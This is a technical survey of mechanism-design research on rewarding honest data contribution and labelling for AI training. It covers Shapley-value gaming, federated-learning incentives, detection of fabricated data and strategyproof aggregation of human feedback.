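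The similarity threshold for a match needs careful tuning. In small tests on real data, photographs needed a threshold of 0.90 or higher, while news articles needed 0.90 or lower. If the threshold is too low, the developer merges data from unrelated contributors and can make cheating more profitable. At 0.85 on the artificial task, a clean split earned 1.84 times honest pay, compared with 1.60 without any grouping. Burnat and Davidson suggest simulating the grouping on a sample of the data first, and abandoning similarity as evidence if no threshold can group copies without also grouping unrelated contributors.

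None of these tests used preference comparisons, for which developers often buy several labels per pair of answers to improve accuracy. Two careful readers who agree will submit identical records. Grouping those records would treat the second opinion as a copy of the first and lose the accuracy it adds. The method looks better suited to red-teaming prompts and written feedback, where two people are unlikely to write nearly the same text independently.

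The guarantee also covers only the payments. If the developer calculates pay from the standard versions but trains its final model on the raw submissions, copied data still has extra influence on the model. The payment rule therefore doesn't deter a contributor who copies data to steer the model and doesn't care about the money.

### Sending different data while the developer measures value

Data Shapley is easier to game when contributors keep their own data. In federated learning, several parties train one model by sharing model updates but not their raw data. To calculate Shapley values, the developer has to ask the parties to retrain on many subsets, and can't see which data they use each time.

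*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a party can exploit this. Suppose a hospital owns 4 of the 12 blocks of data in a project, or a third. A good result on a subset raises the hospital's total value if its blocks make up more than a third of that subset, and lowers it if they make up less. So if the developer requests a subset with two of the hospital's blocks and one from elsewhere, the hospital secretly trains on all four of its blocks to improve the result. If the developer requests one of its blocks and five from elsewhere, the hospital corrupts its data to make the result worse.

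The hospital was honest when the parties trained the main model, so the attack doesn't make that model worse or give the developer a reason for suspicion. In experiments with three parties and 90 runs, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 106% to 210%, depending on how the data was divided between the parties. Because Shapley values add up to a fixed total, the others lost what the attacker gained. Leave-one-out values rose by a much larger percentage because the honest values were close to zero. The attack also worked on Banzhaf values. Beta Shapley, a variant that weights group sizes differently, rose by 16% in one setting and not at all in two others.

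The attack can make later models less accurate if the developer uses Shapley values to choose training data. In one setting, a model trained on the two blocks with the highest values was right 89.9% of the time when everyone was honest and 83.5% of the time after the attack.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, Truth-Shapley, calculates each party's total using only subsets that contain all of that party's data or none of it. A better result on any subset that includes the party's data can only raise that total, so the party never gains by corrupting its data. The method then divides the total among the party's blocks. In the experiments, the attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley values.

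The proof assumes that each party believes its real data gives the best test result of anything it could submit. A party that could get a better result by fabricating data would still do so, and would submit the same fabrication every time. Truth-Shapley also treats each reported party as a separate contributor, so it doesn't protect against one party joining under several names. The next section returns to the problem of combining honest reporting with fair shares when organisations pool data.

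A developer that collects labels centrally can avoid the overvaluation attack more simply by taking each contributor's data once, before valuation begins, and doing all the retraining itself. Contributors then can't send different data for each subset.

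## Pooling data between organisations without free-riding or fabrication

Organisations that keep their own data, like the hospital in the overvaluation attack, often join a pool to get the model rather than money. For example, a laboratory that wants a good reward model but has too little feedback data to train one can add its data to a shared dataset or take part in federated learning. Either way, if every member gets the finished model regardless of what it contributed, members have an incentive to free-ride, as in the earlier example of companies sharing red-teaming data.

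### Why a shared model leaves members collecting too little

Suppose four labs pool N samples, where a sample might be a batch of 1,000 preference comparisons. The model's errors cost each lab 100/N, and each sample a lab collects costs it 1. A lab that collects n samples wants to minimise

100/N + n.

The tenth sample in the pool lowers each lab's error cost from 11.1 to 10, which is worth more than the 1 it costs to collect. The eleventh lowers it by only 0.9, so no lab will collect it. But every sample helps all four labs, and their combined cost for N samples, 400/N + N, is lowest at N = 20. Selfish labs therefore collect half as much data as would be best for the group. With 16 labs, the best total would be 40, but selfish labs would still stop at 10.

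Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan prove a general version of this in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) for parties whose data comes from the same source. The party with the lowest costs collects only what it would have collected alone, and the others contribute nothing. If one of the four labs can collect a sample for 0.64, it collects 12.5 and the other three collect none. If a task is too expensive for any single party to attempt, no one collects any data.

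### Giving better models to those who contribute more

They propose making the accuracy of the model a party receives depend on how much data it sent. The organiser can lower a model's accuracy by training on part of the data or by adding noise. A party that sends no more than it would have collected for itself gets a model trained only on its own data. Each sample beyond that improves the party's model by an amount worth slightly more than the sample costs, until the model is as accurate as one trained on all the pooled data.

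In the example, a lab on its own would collect 10 samples and have an error cost of 10. If it sends m samples, and m is above 10, it gets a model with an error cost of

10 − (1 + ε)(m − 10),

where ε is a small bonus. Every lab keeps collecting until it has earned the full model, at about 18.7 samples each. The organiser never has to hand out a worse model, because the threat is enough.

| Arrangement | Samples per lab | Total | Each lab's cost, including errors |
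|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab works alone | 10 | no pool | 20 |
| Everyone gets the full model, labs share the work equally | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Best for the four labs together | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy depends on contribution | 18.7 | 74.6 | 20 |

The rule collects nearly four times as much data as would be best for the labs, and leaves them no better off than if they had worked alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that contributors never gain under their rule, because it is designed to collect as much data as possible and uses the whole benefit of cooperation to make the model more accurate. That may suit a government that wants safer self-driving cars, their example, but labs designing their own pool would probably want to keep some of the benefit.

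With four similar labs, a minimum contribution works better. A lab that must send 5 samples to get the pooled model, and otherwise gets one trained only on its own data, has a total cost of 10 if it sends exactly 5 and 20 if it stays out. The organiser has to know the labs' costs to set the right minimum. Karimireddy and colleagues also describe schedules that lead parties to reveal their costs honestly, though this leaves the organiser somewhat worse off.

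In *One for One, or All for All*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) study how to divide data collection when each party only needs its model to reach a certain accuracy. They call a division stable if no party could send less and still reach its target, and envy-free if no party could still reach its target after swapping contributions with someone who sends less. If each of the four labs needs an error cost of 5 or lower, any division of 20 samples is stable, even if one lab collects them all, but only an equal split of 5 each is envy-free.

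Real parties need different data, which makes a stable division harder to find and increases the total data it requires. In some settings, no stable division exists. In others, even the one that needs the least data requires more than the best plan, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of parties. Blum and colleagues tested federated averaging, the standard way to combine updates in federated learning, and found that many parties could have cut their contributions to 25%, or even 1%, and still met their targets.

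### Why counting samples invites fabrication

These rules assume that every sample is real. A lab that owes 5 samples can have a chatbot invent them. If the fakes do no harm, the pool has 15 real samples, so the fabricator's total cost falls from 10 to 6.7, while the honest labs' costs rise to 11.7 each. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would need some way to verify data.

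Counting also ignores differences in quality. *Unravelling in collaborative learning* considers parties that each know how good their own data is but not how good the others' data is. Owners of good data have the least to gain from a pool of unknown quality, and once they leave, the pool is worth less to everyone else. In the paper's model, either nobody stays or only the owner of the worst data does. It proposes payments between parties or, where money can't change hands, checks that catch false claims about quality with some probability.

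### Comparing each submission with the others' data

An organiser with no known answers to check against can test whether a party's data looks like everyone else's. Statisticians call this a two-sample test, but a party can sometimes improve its result by adding fake data. Suppose several labs are estimating how often a chatbot's answers are harmful, and they initially think a rate near one half is most likely. One lab checks four answers and finds three harmful. Four answers are weak evidence, so it expects the other labs to find a rate of about 62.5% rather than 75%. If its reward depends on how close its average is to theirs, it can expect to earn more by inventing one harmless answer, which lowers its rate to 60%.

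*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that removes this temptation. The organiser and the parties agree on a prior, which the organiser uses to turn each party's submission into the best possible forecast of the other parties' data. The party's loss is the squared error of that forecast. The organiser has already corrected for weak evidence, so the party can't improve the forecast by altering its data. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and sending more real data lowers the expected loss as long as the data is still informative.

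Few people could write down a prior for text or images, so there is a simpler version without one. The organiser picks one item at random from the other parties' data and sets aside the rest for comparison, perhaps after moving some of it to the party's submission as a top-up. It then converts every item into a number, such as one coordinate of a language model's internal representation. If the randomly chosen item has the value t, the party's loss is

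(F_own(t) − F_others(t))²,

where F_own(t) is the share of the party's items with values at or below t, and F_others(t) is the same share for the comparison data. If 40% of the party's items and 50% of the others' are at or below t, the loss is 0.01. The organiser averages this over hundreds of such coordinates, and a lower loss earns a higher reward. The reward can be money or access to more of the other parties' data.

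The simpler version is only approximately truthful. Clinton and colleagues prove that dishonesty can't lower a party's expected loss by more than

¼ × (1/n + 1/z),

where n is the number of items in the party's submission, including any top-up, and z is the number in the comparison set. This gets very small in a large pool, but so do the losses that determine the rewards. Suppose each item costs 20 cents to collect, the features vary continuously and there is no top-up. Going from 500 items to 1,000 then lowers the average loss by only 0.00017, so a full point of loss has to be worth $600,000 to cover the extra $100. At that rate, if the others hold 10,000 items, an honest party with 1,000 items loses about $110 on average. The theorem allows a gain from cheating of up to $165, which is more than the party has to lose, so it doesn't rule out profitable fabrication.

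The experiments are more encouraging. Clinton and colleagues gave each party 500 real questions from a reading-comprehension dataset and had one party double its submission with fakes from a small language model of about a billion parameters. That party's average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. With 2,500 real questions per party, it rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. Fake flower photographs also increased the loss. Ordinary two-sample tests caught these fakes too, but in simpler simulations each of the three tests tried rewarded some kind of fabrication. Fakes from a current language model would probably be harder to spot.

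For preference data, the features have to capture how the labels relate to the text, for example whether the chosen answer is the longer or the more cautious one. If they describe only the prompts and answers, a party can pass the test by attaching random labels to real conversations.

### Scoring models and updates by agreement

In federated learning, the organiser never sees the parties' data but can compare the models they train. Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, run every party's model on the same unlabelled items and treat the predictions as that party's reports. They pay by Correlated Agreement, which rewards parties for agreeing more on the same item than they do across different items.

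The two-label analysis requires every honest model to be better than chance and the models' mistakes to be independent. If honest models are as accurate as any model could be, the scheme stays truthful as long as fewer than half of the parties are malicious. Less accurate honest models lower that limit, for example to 37.5% if a perfect model is possible but honest ones are wrong 20% of the time.

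Liu and Wei tested the scores on two image-recognition models by changing up to half of each model's predictions. Scores mostly fell as they changed more predictions, even when the other model's predictions were the only reference. The pattern was more erratic on the harder set of images when 30% of participants were adversarial.

Independence is a strong assumption for language models, because parties often start from the same model. Two parties that return that model unchanged will agree on every item, as will two labellers who always pick the longer answer.

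*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing what changed during training. The method treats each of the model's parameters as an item, and each party reports whether its training raised or lowered that parameter. A party that returns the starting model unchanged therefore earns no reward.

Witt and colleagues also fix a flaw in how organisers have applied Correlated Agreement. The mechanism uses a record of which reports tend to occur together (the Delta matrix). If the organiser estimates this matrix separately for each pair of parties, and one party reverses all its reports while its peer is honest, the mechanism treats their opposite reports as matches and gives the reverser full pay. Witt and colleagues drop the matrix and count only identical reports as a match, which restores Dasgupta and Ghosh's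 original rule. With the labelling example's 80% accuracy, if a fifth of the parties reverse their reports, an honest party scores 0.108 on average and a reverser scores −0.108. Honest parties score higher as long as fewer than half reverse.

Like the original, the rule requires different reports to occur together less often than they would by chance. With only two possible reports, this means each party's reports must be right more often than wrong. Witt and colleagues tested the rule on language models that 10 or 20 parties fine-tuned for general instructions, finance, medicine or programming. They had one party try various ways of avoiding the work.

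| What the party submitted | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest update | 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the field |
| Its own update from an earlier round | Lower, and falling with the update's age |
| Honest values for 75% of parameters, random values for the rest | About half the honest reward |
| Honest values for 50% of parameters, random values for the rest | About a quarter of the honest reward |
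| All zeros or random noise | About 0 |
| Honest update with every sign reversed | −0.37 to −0.46 |

No attack earned more than honest training, but some earned part of the reward for much less work. If training is expensive, a party that trains once and keeps sending the same update may still profit more than an honest one. None of the attacks resubmitted the group's latest combined update, which every party can work out from the models it receives. That update would probably resemble the next round's honest updates more closely than a party's own old update does.

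### Paying for honest data and unequal contributions

Agreement scores can be unfair to parties that contribute more. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, point out that one well-known peer-prediction rule always pays two parties the same amount, even if one has much more data. Their scheme combines a truthful score with Shapley values or similar measures of contribution. In their example, the party with 400 data points has a Shapley value of 0.098 and the party with 300 has 0.066.

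The organiser keeps a hidden test set T and chooses a Bayesian model, one that starts from a prior and updates it as data arrives. The value of the data D from any group of parties is

v(D) = log P(T | D) − log P(T),

which measures how much more probable the model considers the test set after learning from D. The organiser calculates this for every group and then works out each party's Shapley value.

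Copying data lowers its expected value because it makes the model overconfident. In the earlier example, the lab that found three harmful answers out of four expects the next answer to be harmful with probability 0.625. If it submits its data three times, the model's estimate of that probability is 0.69. With a single hidden test item, the expected value of the lab's data falls from 0.032 to 0.023.

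Sim and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the parties accept the same model and prior, believe that the hidden test set fits that model, and expect the others to be honest. Each party must also have only one identity, since the scheme doesn't prevent false-name manipulation.

In the main tests, three parties pooled data on subjects such as heart disease and power plants. One party tried submitting half its data, submitting three copies, adding noise to its inputs or answers, and adding mislabelled fake data. Honest submission gave it the highest average Shapley value on every dataset. But when the researchers added a lot of noise to the hidden test set, withholding or spoiling data made the model less confident and sometimes raised the value of the party's data. A cap on rewards also weakened the incentive to be honest, since three copies could earn the same maximum as honest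 data.

If the organiser has no test set, it can hold back part of each party's data and score each party on the other parties' held-back data. Honesty still brought the highest reward in the tests, but a party that sent bad data could lower the others' rewards by spoiling the data used to score them.

Sim and colleagues assume that the organiser can process the parties' data centrally, and leave federated learning to future work. Their method might suit small reward models, because they tested it on Bayesian logistic regression and the Bradley-Terry formula is a form of logistic regression. The method would be much harder to apply to a reward model with billions of parameters.

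### When honest data looks wrong

All these scoring schemes assume that honest parties are learning about the same thing. Suppose ten organisations each ask their users whether 1,000 answers are offensive. Users call 20% of answers offensive in nine of the organisations and 40% in the tenth. With that one yes-or-no feature and no top-up, the tenth organisation's loss under Clinton and colleagues' simpler rule averages about 0.032, more than 200 times what it would be if its users were like those of the other nine. It couldn't reduce this loss by collecting more data, but it could by changing half of its "offensive" labels to "inoffensive", which would remove the information only it could supply.

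Agreement scores have the same problem. In the labelling example, two careful readers with the same standards score 0.18. If their communities prefer opposite answers on 40% of items, the score drops to 0.036. If the communities differ on more than half of the items, honest reporting loses points.

Witt and colleagues argue that their condition holds even when the parties' data differ greatly. They divided images of handwritten digits very unevenly among five parties, so that some had few examples of certain digits, and the condition held for every pair. Even with the most uneven split, an honest party earned 0.039 and a dishonest one lost the same amount. But the parties all agree on which digit an image shows, whereas two communities can disagree about which answer is better.

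Sim and colleagues let parties declare how their data differs, for example that their house prices are higher by a fixed amount, so that the model can adjust for it. This works when the difference is easy to describe in advance, but a community's sense of what is offensive is usually hard to describe that way.

Another approach is to pool data only with similar parties. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) looks for coalitions in which every member gets the best model it can without outsiders. It also shows how a pool can collapse when the party with the most data gains nothing from joining. Once that party leaves, the party with the next most data has nothing to gain either, and so on. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) has each party learn mainly from others whose data resembles its own. On a standard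 image dataset, this gave 63.9% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for parties training alone and 28.9% for one averaged model.

That method improves accuracy but doesn't give parties a reason to be honest. An organiser could combine it with an honesty test that compares parties only within groups serving similar people. The organiser should form these groups beforehand from facts it can check, such as country or type of user. If it groups parties by the data they submit, several fabricators using the same chatbot could end up in a group of their own and confirm each other's fake data. Each group also needs enough independent members for the comparisons to be informative. Clinton and colleagues cite a scheme that directly allows for differences between parties, but it works only for estimating averages from bell-curve data.

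None of the experiments described here used preference comparisons. The closest are Witt and colleagues' tests on instruction data for language models, but those tests split each dataset evenly and at random, so the parties did not differ in their users' tastes. In a pool of preference data, a low score might reflect such a difference, so the organisers should treat it as a reason to audit a party's records, and withhold the model only if they find fabrication.

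## Limiting what a contributor can gain by steering the model

Some contributors care more about the finished model than about their pay. Suppose five people decide how strict a chatbot should be on a scale from 1 to 10, and they want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If they report honestly and the developer takes the average, the result is 5. The person who wants 8 can raise it to 5.4 by reporting 10. If all five adjust their reports this way, they end up reporting 1, 1, 3, 10 and 10. The average happens to be 5 again, but the developer can no longer tell what most of them wanted.

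The median, or middle report, stays at 5 whether the last person reports 8 or 10. She could move it only by reporting less than 5, which would make the chatbot even less strict. The same reasoning applies to the other four, so the median is strategyproof, meaning that honesty is a best choice whatever the others report.

That guarantee holds when people disagree only about where the model should fall on a single scale, and each likes a result less the further it is from their ideal. But chatbots have many qualities, and developers usually collect comparisons of answers instead of asking how strict the model should be. Paying for effort doesn't help, since contributors who want to steer the model would read the answers anyway.

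### How a reward model counts votes

An and Du liken reward-model training to a Borda count, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version of the analogy. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. If there are unlimited comparisons for a prompt and the reward model can give each answer any reward, the model ranks the answers by their Borda scores. Training adjusts each answer's reward until the average win rate predicted by the Bradley-Terry formula equals the answer's actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so answers that win more often end up with higher rewards.

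*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Most people's first choice is blue, but red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and blue only 6, so a model trained on these comparisons favours red.

Blue's supporters can change this by pretending to like red least. If one does, red and blue tie with 6 wins each. If two do, red drops to 5 wins and blue comes first. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard training works like a Borda count and warned that annotators have this kind of incentive to misreport.

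Someone who can choose which answers are compared may be able to steer the model without lying. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-duplicate answers can change the rewards. Suppose a contributor adds three more shades of red, and people choose between the shades at random. Blue beats every shade by three votes to two, while the original red ties with its copies on average. Blue now averages 15 wins and the original red averages 14.5.

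Many developers collect several labels for each pair and train only on the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the original example, blue then wins when everyone labels honestly, because a majority prefers it to each of the other two colours.

### How one labeller can redirect a model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who try to steer the trained model. Each of k labellers compares n pairs of answers chosen by the developer. A labeller's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy and warmth, and her honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic labeller chooses as if she had different weights. The developer wants the model that gives labellers the highest average satisfaction.

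In a simple case, one labeller cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth.

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both labellers are honest, the developer trains the model to give answer A. But the labeller who wants accuracy can pretend to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy. Answer A's apparent total then drops to 0.50, so the developer chooses answer B instead. Her satisfaction rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the other labeller gets nothing.

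In the worst case, a single labeller can steer the model to an answer that is worthless to everyone else. Suppose ten of eleven labellers each get a satisfaction of almost 1 from answer A, while the eleventh gets nothing from it. Answer B is worth only 0.01 to her and nothing to the rest, but it scores highly on a feature that nobody values. She claims to value that feature ten times as strongly as each of the others values what A offers. Answer B then appears slightly better than A, and the group's total satisfaction falls from almost 10 to 0.01.

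A single labeller can steer the model to an extreme result because the training method lets one person claim a preference as strong as ten other people's combined. A developer could prevent this by limiting the total strength of the preferences it attributes to each labeller.

### Why complete protection can be costly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof training method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, even with unlimited data. For ten labellers, the guarantee is at most a tenth of the best.

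The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s. If a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and nobody can gain by lying, then one voter must be a dictator whose favourite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem with one prompt and one answer for each candidate. Each labeller values her favourite answer at 1, her second choice at slightly less, and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one labeller or choose from only two answers.

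Suppose the method follows one of the k labellers, and her favourite answer is everyone else's least favourite, while her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The total satisfaction is then about 1, although her second choice would have produced almost k. If the method can choose from only two answers, everyone may prefer other answers, and the total would be almost zero.

The limit still applies to methods that choose at random. A strategyproof method that uses chance has to be a lottery over dictators and two-answer rules. Suppose ten labellers all have different favourites but share a second choice. That second choice would have a total value of almost 10, while a randomly chosen dictator would pick a favourite with a total value of about 1.

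Real disagreements may be much milder. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* tested a random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. In all four cases, the random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible satisfaction, and the loss was smaller where majorities were larger. The test assumed the recorded choices were honest, so it measures how much satisfaction is lost by using a strategyproof rule, not whether people would try to manipulate other rules.

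### Taking the median of people's preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an approximately strategyproof method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make a labeller's observed choices most probable.) It has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights for each labeller that very probably contains the ones she reported with.
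3. For every combination of weights within those ranges, take the median across labellers, separately for each feature.
4. Score each possible model by its result under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

The pessimism in the fourth step protects against models that look good only because the estimates are imprecise. In the example with eleven labellers, the median weight on the feature nobody cares about is zero however much one person claims to value it, so answer A wins.

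The guarantee requires that a model can have more or less of each feature without affecting the others, so the achievable combinations of features must form a hyperrectangle. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, so each feature is in effect decided by majority vote. A labeller who wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, because her weight is already positive.

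Text often doesn't allow such independent choices, because an answer can't be both very complete and very short. Suppose three labellers must choose between a complete answer and a short one.

| | Weight on completeness | Weight on brevity |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller | 1 | 3 |
| Second labeller | 2 | 1 |
| Third labeller | 5 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

The short answer wins by 3 to 2. The second labeller prefers the complete one, so she reports a weight of 4 on completeness. That raises the median to 4, and the complete answer wins. When features compete, the outcome depends on the size of the median as well as its sign, so labellers can again gain by exaggerating.

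Even if the box assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can change the sign of a median. The most a labeller can gain by misreporting is of order

κ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and κ is larger when her comparisons provide little information about some of them. Four times as many comparisons per labeller would halve this limit. The labeller can't make κ larger herself, since it depends only on the pairs the developer gave her.

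The shortfall from the best average satisfaction is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n). As the number of labellers grows, the first term shrinks but the second grows. If the number of labellers doubles, each must do four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, which means eight times as many in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved these results but didn't test the method in experiments.

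### Noisy labels and exaggerated preferences

*Algorithmic Impact*, from August 2026, found that a labeller's chance of manipulating standard training depends on how noisy honest labels are. The paper considers a model that chooses between two given answers to each question. If every labeller always picks the answer she prefers, training on the pooled labels has the same effect on people's satisfaction as drawing a labeller at random for each question and following her choice. Standard training is then strategyproof, because a labeller's label matters only if she is drawn, and then she wants it to match her real preference.

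When labels are noisy, a contributor can gain by exaggerating how strongly she prefers an answer. If she prefers it by one point but labels as though she preferred it by two, she picks it 88% of the time instead of 73%. Her gain grows as she exaggerates more. In a group of ten, picking her preferred answer every time instead of 73% of the time raises its share of the labels by 2.7 percentage points.

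This isn't obviously dishonest. If she picks the other answer 27% of the time by mistake, labelling more consistently improves the data, but if she finds the two answers almost equally good, consistent labelling hides that from the developer. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the question by defining misreporting as a change in the underlying weights, so someone who corrects an individual label doesn't count as a manipulator.

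A labeller has the most room to exaggerate when she only slightly prefers one answer. If she prefers it by half a point, she picks it 62% of the time, but at four points she already picks it 98% of the time and has little to gain by exaggerating.

The result for noise-free labels also depends on how the trained model is used. In the colour example, a supporter of blue who falsely claims to prefer green to red gets a worse outcome if the model later has to choose between those two. A chatbot that can produce any of the three colours may never have to make that choice, so the lie does her little harm. Since chatbots write their own answers, noise-free labels alone probably wouldn't stop people from steering them.

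### Charging people for their influence

A developer can keep using the average if people must pay for their influence on it. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments charge each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose each of the five people who disagree about strictness has a loss, in dollars, equal to the square of the difference between the result and their ideal. Without the person who wants 8, the average would be 4.25 and the other four would lose $8.75 in total. With her honest report, the average is 5 and they lose $11, so she pays the difference of $2.25.

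| Her report | Average | Her own loss | Charge | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | 5.0 | $9.00 | $2.25 | $11.25 |
| 10 | 5.4 | $6.76 | $5.29 | $12.05 |

If she exaggerates, she gets a result she likes better, but her charge rises by more than she gains. The charge makes her count everyone else's losses as her own, so she does best when the developer minimises the group's real total loss. The person who wants 5 pays nothing, because the average would be the same without their report.

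*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to groups that share a model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The provider trains a model to maximise the total satisfaction of all members, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

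Without payments, groups usually have a reason to lie. For example, a group that sees at least some value in every answer can gain by understating the value of its least favorite, whatever the other groups report. The provider sets each group's payment by comparing the final model with one trained without that group's report. It scores each model on how well it satisfies the other groups, including the drift penalty in the score, and charges the group the difference.

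With n groups, this requires n extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can choose the comparison model from versions saved during the main training run. This requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty, because the group's own report influenced those versions. Alternatively, the provider can train a separate model without the group and stop early. This preserves the guarantee, but the charge may be negative, in which case the provider has to pay the group.

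A simpler payment formula is unlikely to avoid this trade-off. Sun and colleagues prove that for common drift penalties, any payment rule that makes honesty a best choice equals the VCG charge plus an amount that the group's own report can't affect. They also show that if noise changes each reported reward by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model.

Their experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and two groups with different preferences. In the first test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. In the second, one wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted summaries of high general quality. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. One group tried overstating its size or exaggerating how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Both tactics produced a model it liked better,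 but after paying the charge, it did best by being honest in every case tested.

The groups were simulated, with reward models representing their opinions. To save computation, the researchers chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report. The tests show that exaggeration can change a real language model in a group's favour and that the charges offset the gain, but not whether real organisations would understand the charges or agree to pay them.

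Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose similar charges for individual labellers, who divide 100% between the possible answers according to how much they like each one. In their example, the developer takes the lowest percentage that anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. One labeller favours the first of two answers by 60% to 40%, while everyone else favours the second by 80% to 20%. Honest reports give the first answer 33%. If the first labeller instead claims to favour it by 87% to 13%, that answer gets the 60% the labeller wanted, however many people disagree.

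Park and colleagues charge each labeller an amount equal to the distance their report adds between the combined result and the other labellers' views. They prove that honesty is then a best choice whatever the others report. Labellers don't usually pay to work, but they suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax or a company could use negative payments. A company could also subtract the charge from a fixed fee without changing the incentive to be honest.

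VCG payments stop individuals, but not groups, from gaining by misreporting. If the people who want strictness levels of 6 and 8 both report 10, the average rises to 6.2, and their combined losses and charges fall from $12.50 to $10.50. The person who wants 8 gains enough to compensate the other. The median report would still be 5.

### Giving accurate labellers more influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence itself as the reward. In each round, labellers report the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer trains on a weighted average of their reports. Customers then use the model, and the developer learns from their experience which answer was really better. It updates each labeller's weight with the formula

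new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α controls how harshly it punishes errors.

Labellers are assumed to want the largest total weight over time. A labeller who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. With five labellers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.12. If all her beliefs are like this one and she always exaggerates, she can expect to finish with about a third of the weight she would have had by reporting honestly.

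Hao and Duan compare the weighted average with the most accurate labeller, whom the developer can identify only afterwards. They prove that the average gap in squared error per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, which doesn't happen with a simple average. Their simulations show the same pattern, but they use randomly generated labeller preferences and right answers.

They also conclude that the median isn't truthful, which seems to contradict the strictness example. The results differ because their analysis assumes that labellers want the developer to select their own report, which leads them all to move their reports towards the same number. In the strictness example, a person who wants a strict chatbot gains nothing by having her report selected if she had to ask for a lenient chatbot.

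The same assumption limits their own method. A labeller who wants to steer the model could report honestly for 99 rounds to build influence, then lie in the last round, when they have no future influence to lose. The method also relies on finding the labeller who best predicts a right answer that customers eventually reveal, so it suits factual questions and forecasts of what customers will like. On questions of personal preference, it would give the most influence to people whose tastes match the customers'.

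### Strong minorities and realistic threats

Medians can override a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3. The average weight is 0.6, so adding more of the feature would increase total satisfaction, but the median is −1, so the median method minimizes the feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof that their method approaches the best model relies on the median getting close to the average in large groups, which doesn't happen here however many labellers take part.

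A rule that takes into account how strongly people feel invites exaggeration unless exaggerating carries a penalty, but ignoring intensity will sometimes harm a minority with strong preferences. *Algorithmic Impact* proposes guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of satisfaction, such as what they would get from a model that chooses at random. In the Community Alignment data, this minimum protected the people who would have lost most but lowered average satisfaction. The paper doesn't prove that people would report honestly under this rule.

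VCG payments do reflect the strength of preferences, but in money, so contributors who can afford to pay more have more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives often impractical, and Hao and Duan mention complicated billing. These objections seem weaker for organisations that already share the cost of a model, as in Sun and colleagues' setting, but volunteers receive no fee from which a charge could be deducted.

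Most labellers probably couldn't carry out the manipulations in these papers either. The labeller who pretended to dislike warmth had to know what the other labeller wanted, how the two answers scored and how the developer would combine the reports. Contractors rarely know any of this, and some may not even have a stable view to promote. The median method requires a reward model for each annotator, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should establish whether annotators have stable preferences before they build such models.

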